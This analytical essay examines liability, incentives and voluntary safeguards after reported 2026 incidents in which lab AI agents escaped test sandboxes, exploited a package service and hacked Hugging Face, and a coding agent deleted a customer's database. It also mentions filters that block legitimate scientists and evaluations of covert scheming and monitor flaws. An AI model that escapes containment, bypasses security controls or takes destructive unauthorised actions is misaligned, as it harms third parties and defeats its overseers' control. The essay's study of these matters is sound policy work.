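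The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. They could be far higher if it counted a violation for every person who read a misleading statement. A court order would probably matter more, because Bonta wants one requiring monitoring and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

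The case supports Huang's view in one respect, because a state has found a way to challenge an internal test without a new AI law. But if Bonta wins such an order, a judge will in effect be writing containment rules for a single lab, and those rules might come late. A nuisance case that several California cities and counties brought against lead paint makers in 2000 was not settled until 2019.

### Acts that nobody directed

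OpenAI said the July attack involved "dangerous actions that no human directed". The lack of human direction would not excuse the company from a negligence claim, which depends on whether it took reasonable care against foreseeable harm. OpenAI called the attack unprecedented, but its agents had already reached the internet without permission in May, so it would struggle to argue that another escape was unforeseeable.

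Courts could go further and hold a company responsible even if it was careful. An employer usually has to pay for harm an employee does in the course of work, and the owner of an escaped tiger is liable without proof of carelessness. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes the lack of established doctrine for failures of autonomous agents, and no settled rule determines whether courts should treat an AI agent like an employee, a tiger or an ordinary tool. Criminal charges would be harder to bring, because the main federal law against hacking covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, so prosecutors would need evidence of what someone at the lab knew and intended.

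When several companies supply parts of an agent, each can blame the others. The deletion of PocketOS's database, for example, involved Cursor's agent, Anthropic's model and Railway's credential. A court would have to divide responsibility among the companies, and their contracts might limit what PocketOS could recover.

Product liability would help some victims because they can often recover for a defective design without proving that the maker was careless. But it normally applies to things a company sells or distributes. The Florida Attorney General's Office is suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, which the company released and marketed, but the model that did most of the damage in July was never for sale. California's complaint refers to "the known testing of a dangerous product", as quoted in AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), but neither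 of its claims requires the court to decide whether an internal model is a product.

If an AI model isn't legally a product, someone harmed by a hacking test would have to prove negligence or persuade a court to treat such tests like blasting with explosives, for which companies can be liable even when they take care. Congress could settle the question by passing the draft SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

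### Security products and the standard of care

Nvidia's platform could change what courts consider reasonable care. The classic American case concerns two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm in 1928. Neither had a working radio, so their crews missed the weather reports. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in 1932 Judge Learned Hand ruled that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could not defeat a negligence claim just by showing that other labs had the same problem.

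Hand later proposed a test under which a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. The lab in the example would fail this test because it refused to spend $0.6 billion to prevent $1 billion of expected harm. It would still have saved money by refusing, so a strict legal standard can't by itself solve the problem of limited assets.

OpenShell is free, so a company that did not use it could not object much to the price, but it could cite the work of writing policies and the useful access its agents would lose. Nvidia released the software in March, before the July attack, but OpenAI could argue that it was new and lacked independent testing. A plaintiff would also have to show that OpenShell would have prevented the harm, which would be hard if a sensible policy would have let the agents keep using the package service they broke through.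 Independent tests would strengthen the case against companies that did not use such a product.

Installing OpenShell would not be a complete defence either. A company that left it set to log violations instead of blocking them would create a dated record of warnings it ignored. A careless company might respond by keeping fewer logs, which is a good reason for a rule that requires logging.

### The dispute over liability shields

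Bessent told the House committee that a liability exemption "is what they [the labs] are asking for", though CNA noted that he did not name any company. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that he said on CNBC that OpenAI's management was responsible for the July attack and that labs could slow down whenever they liked. Huang has raised the same objection.

The public record doesn't support the charge against Anthropic. Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver, not for protection from victims' claims, and his November outline would keep companies liable. When Anthropic's draft of a federal bill leaked in September, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the text "preserves the role of state common law on liability" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

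The evidence against OpenAI is better. It had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harms caused by AI, according to FedScoop. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed a separate Illinois bill requiring outside safety audits, according to *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026). OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company did not need an antitrust waiver to work with its rivals on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. His statement doesn't show whether OpenAI still wants limits on liability.

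Shielding companies from lawsuits is sometimes a good idea. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue that courts make mistakes, and that fear of unpredictable lawsuits can deter companies from work that benefits society. They suggest that meeting a government safety standard should sometimes protect a company from suits entirely and sometimes only reduce the penalty. For an AI lab, reducing the penalty seems safer, because a standard may miss a danger that the lab knows about. Either option needs a good standard, and the United States has no binding one for how labs contain agents during hacking tests.

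## Who gains from each position

Bessent and Huang suspect the labs of wanting protection for themselves. Critics of Nvidia suspect it of recommending a remedy that it sells. Both suspicions have some basis, because each camp stands to make money from the policy it favours, though some of the people involved have suffered for what they said.

### Nvidia

Nvidia earns most of its money from the chips on which labs train and run their models, so a slowdown could cut its sales. Anthropic alone has agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion, under terms that extend into 2029, for computing power that runs on Nvidia chips. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* cites Anthropic's prospectus for this figure. Anthropic will also spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from two smaller cloud companies, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its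 S-1*.

Nvidia receives only part of that $206.5 billion, since the cloud companies buy the chips and keep the rental income. Anthropic also can't cancel most of its cloud contracts. A delay of a few months would therefore hurt Nvidia mainly through future orders.

Nvidia could also gain from safety work, because evaluating models requires chips. The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Develops Tools to Tackle Rogue AI Risks* quotes Huang's prediction that the computing needed to develop a model would rise "by a factor of 10, because the evaluation is so rigorous". His other figures don't support so large an increase. He says labs put about 80% of their effort into capability and expects the balance to flip. If a lab that uses 80 units of computing on capability and 20 on evaluation keeps the 80 and flips the ratio, evaluation rises to 320 and the total to 400, four times the original amount. If it keeps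 the total at 100 and moves computing from capability to evaluation, Nvidia sells nothing extra.

Nvidia could still do well under a slowdown if labs spent the extra time on testing. It has a clearer reason to oppose the tighter limits on chip exports to China that are also part of Amodei's plan.

The platform also helps Nvidia sell hardware. OpenShell is free, but Sentry runs only on Nvidia's servers. HotHardware noted that AMD, Intel, Google, Meta and OpenAI were missing from the list of partners, and attributed their absence to competition with Nvidia in chips. A law that made Nvidia's design the official standard would put those companies at a disadvantage.

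Nvidia paid $13 billion for Hugging Face, the main place where developers share open models, so rules restricting such models would reduce the value of that purchase. But Hugging Face and the platform are small compared with Nvidia's chip business. On the day it launched the platform, Nvidia announced plans to buy back another $150 billion of its own shares with money from that business.

### The frontier labs

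Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, and the first day's trading valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The company told investors that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most capable models (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). More than 80% of its revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old (Yeni Şafak, *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*).

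A company in that position would lose customers quickly if it slowed down alone. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that take fewer, according to Yeni Şafak. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will admit evaluators on its own but wants the rest of pacing to apply to the whole industry. He adds that Anthropic's business plan relies on AI improving AI, the process that Amodei wants to limit. Anthropic has since started its 14-day wait without its rivals, which goes slightly further than the prospectus led investors to expect.

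A slowdown that bound every competitor would be much more comfortable for Anthropic, because each new Claude would stay near the front for longer. If only American labs had to slow down, cheap Chinese models would catch up, which may be the worst result for Anthropic's shareholders. The research group Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by only about four months, and the Chinese company Moonshot charges half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5. American labs are already cutting prices, OpenAI by 80% in July and Anthropic by 20% for Opus in September.

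The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* suggests another motive: in a slower race, labs could spend less without fear of being overtaken. This motive fits OpenAI, whose losses have been growing, better than Anthropic. By the end of September, Anthropic had committed about $895 billion, nearly all of it to computing and infrastructure, and it must pay much of that even if it trains more slowly. It was also hardly short of money, with about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

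OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027, possibly for more than one reason. Altman cites safety, The American Conservative suspects the company's losses are the reason, and Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI wants to see how the market receives Anthropic.

Warnings of catastrophe may also work as advertising, because a model that could take over the internet sounds very capable. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) notes that some critics dismissed the labs' earlier warnings as hype. Anthropic's prospectus offers a test of this theory. It mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and risks fill nearly a third of its 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But companies going public routinely list everything that could go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.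 Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, thinks it plays the danger down and tries to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. If Anthropic used alarm mainly to raise its share price, it would probably have stressed the danger there. However, investors had already had six weeks to read Amodei's essay, so the company may not have needed to repeat the warnings.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

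In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" to describe alliances between people who support a regulation on principle and people who profit from it. Baptists in the American South had campaigned for laws against Sunday alcohol sales because they thought such sales immoral. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the same laws because legal shops had to close for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass such a law, and the bootleggers had money to spend on keeping it in place. Yandle argued that a regulation with both kinds of supporter is more likely to pass and to last.

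Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) applies the idea to Amodei, but casts him as both the preacher and the bootlegger. Anthropic has accepted outside evaluators and wants governments to require its competitors to accept them too. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. A company can benefit from a rule it has to obey if the rule burdens its competitors more.

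The cost of evaluators shows how that might work. Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. ABC Money's *Accenture-Anthropic Deal Puts $1bn Each Behind AI Safety* (2026) puts this at about $200 million a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion at an annual rate, so the evaluators would cost about 0.3% of its revenue. A developer with revenue of $500 million, the level at which California's heavier duties begin, would have to spend 40% of its revenue to match that. It could use fewer evaluators, though, and the computing thresholds in the main federal bills would exempt most start-ups.

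Il Foglio also cites the $5.3 billion that organisations reported spending on US federal lobbying in 2025, and infers that companies want rules that suit them. That total covers every industry and includes lobbying to block rules and win contracts, so it is weak evidence about AI labs in particular.

Yandle's theory explains who supports a law, but a law can do good even if some of its supporters are greedy. Closing the shops on Sundays may have reduced drunkenness even though bootleggers profited. The theory is more useful for examining a law's details, since a company that wants both safety and profit will tend to choose the version of a rule that suits it. Amodei's November outline holds up fairly well on this point, because it would keep labs liable for harm and let states go further. Anthropic's leaked draft bill does worse. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, objected that it would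 override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a model. In a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei accepted that some of the actions Calvin criticised were mistakes.

Karpf believes Amodei means what he writes, but objects that every proposal benefits Anthropic and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's listing.

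The opponents of regulation have a similar alliance. Writers who distrust cartels and state power supply the principle, and Nvidia has chips to sell.

### Who pays the evaluators

The American Conservative claims that two of the outsiders who are supposed to check Anthropic have ties to the company. It says METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. It also says Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years.

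METR's statement neither confirms nor refutes the first claim. It names donors including the Audacious Project (a charitable initiative run by TED), several foundations and Britain's AI Security Institute. Open Philanthropy is not among them, but the list ends with "many others". METR's profile *Holden Karnofsky*, written while he still worked at Open Philanthropy, confirms the personal connection. It described him as an unpaid adviser with a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife.

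METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free access to their models. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once acknowledged that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". She explained in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was then willing to take limited donations from individual lab employees. METR's *Why donate?* now excludes any gift made by frontier companies' employees or at their direction.

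METR's published work is better evidence of its independence than its list of donors. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR was criticising the argument, not finding that the risk was high, but an evaluator eager to please Anthropic would probably have criticised a less important claim.

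The second claim is wrong about the money. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building up this kind of work. Anthropic also plans to use other evaluators. But Anthropic does pay Accenture for its evaluations, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better in the long run.

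The American Conservative missed a larger conflict of interest. In December 2025 Anthropic and Accenture formed a joint business group to help other firms use Claude, and Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on it. Accenture therefore earns money from the success of the product it evaluates. On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what independence requires. Accenture appears to fail one of their minimum conditions, which was that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the lab.

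Accenture's shareholders gained from the announcement. The shares rose 6.65% in the surrounding 24 hours, adding roughly $7.5 billion to the company's value, based on the earnings figures in ABC Money. Evaluators would gain from a law that required their services, though METR, a nonprofit, would gain staff and influence instead of profits.

### Security vendors, open models and governments

Nvidia lists Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks among the platform's partners. These companies sell protection, so they gain from frightening incidents and would also gain from a law requiring containment. A slowdown would probably affect them less, because companies need to secure the agents they already have. Their support is good evidence that they expect a market for the platform, but it does little to show that the platform is enough.

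Companies that release open models can earn money by selling access to versions they run themselves, and they would benefit if only the closed labs slowed down. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. A licence requirement for downloadable models could stop that growth in use. The American Conservative wonders whether open models are the real target of Amodei's rules, though it concedes that he doesn't mention them. The rules could stop the growth of open models even if he never intended it.

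Governments buy AI as well as regulate it. In February 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow Claude to be used for "all lawful purposes" and to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Il Foglio argues from this that governments should not control AI, since they built and used poison gas and the atomic bomb. The American Conservative warns that a government which depends on a few labs will protect them from failure. Officials who want to use the strongest models have a reason to be lenient with the companies that make them. An elected prosecutor such as California's Rob Bonta has the opposite incentive, because voters may reward him for taking on an unpopular company.

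### Costs accepted and jobs given up

Amodei answered Calvin with a list of decisions that had cost Anthropic money. The company had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not make any generally available until June, when it had better safeguards against hacking. He thinks the delay probably gave up much of a several-month lead. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block so many legitimate scientists that competitors use this as a selling point. The company refuses to sell to firms controlled from China, and it supports chip export controls even though they annoy partners on whom it is "very dependent". Amodei does not name these partners, but Nvidia fits the description.

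Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's request. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

Calvin's own list of Anthropic's actions includes deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on AI that speeds up AI research. Mowshowitz accepts that the company's sacrifices were substantial, but thinks other considerations forced some of them. The sacrifices and the spending can both be real, because Amodei's strategy depends on keeping Anthropic at the frontier. The company has repeatedly given up revenue for safety, but it has much less of a record of giving up its position at the frontier.

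Huang has made concessions too. He told CNBC that rogue agents are a solvable engineering problem, but that the world is in big trouble if it somehow can't be solved. He gave up little by saying this, since he doesn't expect it to happen. Giving away OpenShell under a licence that lets rivals adapt it was a more substantial concession.

Anthropic and SpaceXAI joined Nvidia's platform even though Amodei and Musk had called for slower frontier AI development. Labs that used safety only as an excuse for rules that keep out competitors would have little reason to promote a free tool that any start-up can use. However, joining required little of either company, and both rely on Nvidia's chips.

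The people who resigned gave up more. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, writing that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He had worked there for four months, and his shares would have vested after six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But he still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he could gain if alarm made AI companies in general look more valuable. He said he had not witnessed Anthropic compromising safety to beat its competitors, but feared it would do so under pressure.

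Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Few companies preparing to sell shares would want a senior employee to write that.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's announcement. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's partly through luck. He would count holding progress at its present pace as a success. He also wants more disclosure and independent assessment. He was about to join METR, which provides such assessment, so he has an interest of his own, though a much smaller one than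 a lab's. At least one METR researcher has left for OpenAI, so METR has to judge companies that may later hire its staff.

These resignations are strong evidence that fear inside the labs is sincere. But sincere people can misjudge the size of a risk, and Coxon and Benton may have been more frightened than the colleagues who stayed.

### How to weigh an interested party's argument

A statement should change a listener's mind only to the extent that the speaker was more likely to make it if it was true. Bayes' rule puts this as

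odds after = odds before × P(statement if true) ÷ P(statement if false)

Suppose a listener initially thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. The probabilities below are invented to show how the rule works.

| Speaker | Would say it if true | Would say it if false | Ratio | Listener's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with nothing at stake | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| Company that profits from the claim | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
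| Employee who loses by saying it | 30% | 2% | 15 | 94% |

The company's statement is some evidence, because the company may know more than anyone else, but it is weaker evidence because the company would often have said the same thing even if it were false. An employee's admission against their own interests is strong evidence, even though most employees would have kept quiet.

This applies only to claims that listeners have to take on trust. If others can check the evidence, they can judge the claim without relying on the speaker, whatever the speaker's motive. But interested parties often choose what to publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's evidence on the speed of its research, so readers should also ask what is missing.

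In its launch announcement, Nvidia describes one pattern across the recent incidents, in which "the agent circumvented security controls at the application layer to complete its assigned task". Nvidia has a commercial interest in this description because its product, OpenShell, puts controls outside the application. The description fits the published reports of OpenAI's agents, which exploited flaws in a software service, but not the reports of how Anthropic's agents got online, since a configuration error had left the connection open. Nvidia's description is therefore too broad, although OpenShell's default block on internet access might have prevented Anthropic's incidents.

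Sentry's ability to stop an agent within milliseconds has to be taken on trust for now. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Huang asks companies to have confidence in any product they release. Nvidia presumably has that confidence in Sentry, but an outside test is still needed.

Amodei's forecast that agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months also rests partly on independent evidence and partly on his word. It assumes that models are quickly becoming much better at hacking, which Britain's AI Security Institute, which sells no models, has confirmed on networks it built. Only Amodei's word supports the date and the step from one simulated company to the whole internet. He has seen unreleased models, which gives his forecast some credibility, but he also leads Anthropic, which would benefit from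 the rules he proposes. The company could strengthen the claim by letting outsiders publish tests of those models.

Otherwise people will have to wait until 12 September 2027, when Amodei's twelve months run out. If no such attack has happened by then, that will count against the forecast, unless the labs have slowed down and he can argue that the precautions worked.

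## Whether voluntary measures hold under competition

A lab can want to be careful and still rush because it expects its rivals to rush. More than 1,300 lab employees described this pressure in the letter that Klein asked Huang about. A simple game shows how the pressure works and what could relieve it.

### A game between two labs

Two labs each decide whether to take care or rush. The numbers below are invented. They stand for everything a lab's owners value, such as profit and reputation, and higher is better.

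| | Lab B takes care | Lab B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A takes care | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| Lab A rushes | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Suppose two competing companies, A and B, each choose whether to take care or rush. If A expects B to take care, A gets 3 by also taking care and 4 by rushing, because rushing wins it some of B's customers. If A expects B to rush, A gets 0 by taking care and 1 by rushing. Rushing is better for A either way, and the same reasoning applies to B. So both rush and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by taking care. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

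Now suppose that a lab has to pay a penalty, p, for rushing. It then gets 4 − p by rushing against a careful rival and 1 − p against a rushing one, while taking care still earns 3 or 0. If p is more than 1, taking care is better in both cases. A market reward for care, r, works the same way, because 3 + r is more than 4 and r is more than 1 once r passes 1. A lab that faces both will take care if

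p + r > 1

A risk of lawsuits worth 0.6 and customer loyalty worth 0.6 would be enough together, though neither would be enough alone.

If a lab that rushes has a chance q of being caught and the fine is F, it expects to pay q × F. That amount has to exceed 1 to deter rushing, so the fine must be above 5 if the chance is 20%, or above 1.25 if inspectors raise the chance to 80%. If the fine is zero, better inspection deters rushing only if customers or investors react to what the inspectors find.

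Labs also compete for years, so each can punish the other later. Suppose each lab takes care until the other rushes, and then rushes in every later round. Let d be the value a lab places on the next round compared with the present one. Taking care forever is worth 3 ÷ (1 − d), while rushing now is worth 4 + d ÷ (1 − d), so care pays if

d > 1/3

Even fairly impatient labs could therefore cooperate without any fine. But each must be able to see whether the other has rushed, and much of what labs do with internal models is secret. Later rounds must also matter to both labs. A lab that expects a few months' lead in self-improving AI to settle the contest will care little about what happens afterwards.

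Anthropic delayed its next large training run without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI kept its own on hold after the July attack, so the game is too pessimistic in predicting that no lab will take care alone. Those delays lasted weeks or months, though, and the game is a better guide to what happens when a lab would lose its position by taking care.

### Where Huang, Amodei and the regulators disagree

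Huang in effect believes that p + r is already more than 1. He expects customers to prefer safe products and courts to punish harm, so he thinks a lab that rushes is making a business mistake.

Investors' reaction to the incidents is some evidence against him. In late September, two months after admitting responsibility for the July attack, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu. Anthropic disclosed four break-ins before it held the largest stock market listing on record. Both companies might be worth more without the incidents, but they could evidently bear any loss in value.

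Amodei thinks a careful lab can increase the reward for being careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In his November essay, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices made them choose it. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

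This is Amodei's own account, and he gives no figures. The mechanism is plausible because labs compete hard for researchers. But recruits can reward only what they know about, so an unannounced repair to a sandbox won't attract them the way a published policy may. Amodei also accepts that commercial competition pushes labs in the opposite direction, and that a leading lab speeds up the whole field. He now wants legislation as well, which suggests he doesn't expect the recruiting advantage to be enough by itself.

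Supporters of regulation want to set the penalty directly. A large enough fine would also deter a lab with no reputation for safety to protect.

### Who uses Nvidia's platform

Running agents in a free sandbox is one of the cheaper precautions, so the adoption of Nvidia's platform is a fairly easy test of voluntary action. Nvidia first tried to organise the industry in late July, days after OpenAI's admission. More than 30 companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop shared safety tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*. Members took on no legal obligations.

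The alliance also opposed new restrictions on open models. bluewin's *Nvidia and Tech Giants Form AI Security Alliance* suggests this is why OpenAI and Google stayed out, since such restrictions could strengthen makers of closed models.

Nvidia launched the platform on 28 September with more than 100 partners, but ABC News noted that OpenAI, Meta and Google were not among them. Amazon and Apple had not joined either, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI nu a intrat în consorțiul Nvidia cu peste 100 de companii*, which summarises a TechCrunch report.

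OpenAI's absence was less significant than it seemed. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company supported Nvidia's work and was already collaborating on OpenShell. OpenAI also runs its own security group, Defense Factory, with support from Anthropic, Google and Amazon's cloud business.

In its next big announcement, on 21 October, Nvidia described OpenAI, Meta, Google Cloud and Amazon's AWS as "working with" a new blueprint for running agents on OpenShell. In most cases this meant that customers could run agents built on these companies' models, or run the software on their clouds, not that the companies had put their own agents inside it.

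In November Nvidia donated OpenShell to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after open-source software. The project's users will now govern it, according to ITPro's *The Jensen Huang controversy overshadowed a major open source announcement at Nvidia*. That should make OpenShell more acceptable to Nvidia's competitors, and Google is already working with Nvidia to connect it to Google's system for managing agents.

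The announcements between September and December describe very different levels of commitment:

| Company | What it is doing with the platform |
|---|---|
| ServiceNow | Sells an agent, Arc, whose limits OpenShell enforces |
| SpaceXAI | Uses the platform for Cursor coding agents and Grok models |
| Anthropic | Supports OpenShell for customers who host their own Claude agents |
| SAP | Is building OpenShell into its software for creating agents |
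| BBVA and Santander | Are exploring the blueprint |
| OpenAI, Meta, Google | Let customers run agents built on their models inside OpenShell; OpenAI and Google also do technical work with Nvidia |

SpaceXAI's use is encouraging because Cursor was the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, but a customer would still need a policy that forbids such a deletion.

The totals for OpenShell's use are hard to interpret. In November, *Nvidia передала независимому фонду систему защиты автономных ИИ-агентов* (2026) reported that more than 100 organisations used OpenShell and that developers had made over 10,000 changes to its code. Nvidia's count of "hundreds of organizations" on 1 December included those that contribute code or develop extensions. Neither figure measures how many agents run inside OpenShell, or how many operators have switched it from logging violations to blocking them.

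Companies have mostly adopted the platform for products they sell to other businesses, where a customer may pay for better control. The July attack came from an internal test, which has no customer to pay for such control. Nvidia said in October that it was working with model builders on OpenShell for "advanced model research", but did not name them. No frontier lab appears to have announced that it runs its own hacking tests inside OpenShell. A lab might have good reasons to use its own sandbox, but outsiders then have even less information to judge whether that sandbox is adequate.

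### The White House accord and its deadlines

The White House accord of 29 September covers internal work, since its technical safeguards apply during training as well as use. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that these safeguards should monitor for biological and chemical dangers as well as hacking. The six signatories (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) also agreed to have an internal oversight team, an outside auditor and a board committee.

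The accord has no penalties and doesn't require the companies to publish what their auditors find. In the game's terms, an auditor raises the chance that someone notices rushing, but the fine stays at zero. Bad findings could still have consequences if they leaked or a worried board acted on them.

President Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, five days after the signing. As of early October, he had not given it any role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) by the law firm Crowell & Moring. That would put the deadline around 1 February 2027.

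The accord originally had no timetable. On 3 December the task force met representatives of the six companies and announced several dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists:

- **By 31 December 2026:** each company forms its internal team, hires an external auditor and announces a process for controls that keep models out of systems they should not access.
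- **By 31 January 2027:** each company has minimum internal standards for those controls, and "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

The dates make the accord easier to check, because journalists can ask each company in January whether it has hired an auditor. But a company could meet every deadline with a weak auditor and low standards, since the standards are internal and presumably each company can write its own. The board meeting is also only an aim.

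A company that breaks a promise might still face legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a member of the task force. California is suing OpenAI on a similar claim under state law. But such suits also give companies a reason to promise less.

### Outside evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than the accord by allowing embedded evaluators, as Amodei and Altman both promised on 12 September. This is the best recent example of a race to the top, because a rival matched a burdensome practice within hours without any law requiring it. The two companies then carried out the promise rather differently.

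In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November METR was able to publish its alarming estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing, but without most of its best evidence.

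OpenAI began with a smaller trial from 21 July to 11 August, separate from the investigation into the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher. The researchers could study internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them, and the devices they used never left the building. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's agent monitoring system. OpenAI said it had since fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

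OpenAI received a 61-page report on the trial, while the public got a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed, so readers of the summary can't tell how serious the omissions are. The trial was still useful because outsiders found problems that OpenAI's own staff had apparently missed.

On 16 November OpenAI announced a larger programme with four organisations, described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will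 analyse what happens inside models during training.

Apollo has published the most detail about its terms, which makes a comparison with METR's position at Anthropic possible:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Close to an employee's | Agreed claims, models and periods, and approved staff |
| Publication | Its own reports, which Anthropic can't veto | Two reports with independent conclusions |
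| What the company may remove | Narrow redactions | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |

OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If OpenAI removes evidence, Apollo can explain how that affects the conclusions, which is an improvement on the summer trial. But Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can report any refusal to confirm.

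Critics think this falls well short of the employee-like access Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She argues that employees help evaluators find their blind spots (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

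Access to staff Slack messages matters because OpenAI's failure in the summer was largely that staff misread warnings. An evaluator who read those messages might see such a failure immediately, while one with access only to models and training data could miss it.

The labs also have a reason for caution. Reuters reported that AI companies fear evaluators could take secrets to rivals, and METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. A lab that gives outsiders full access bears that risk, while much of the safety benefit goes to the public. This is another small version of the two-lab game, and it may explain why the labs' offers sounded the same in September but OpenAI's had become narrower by November.

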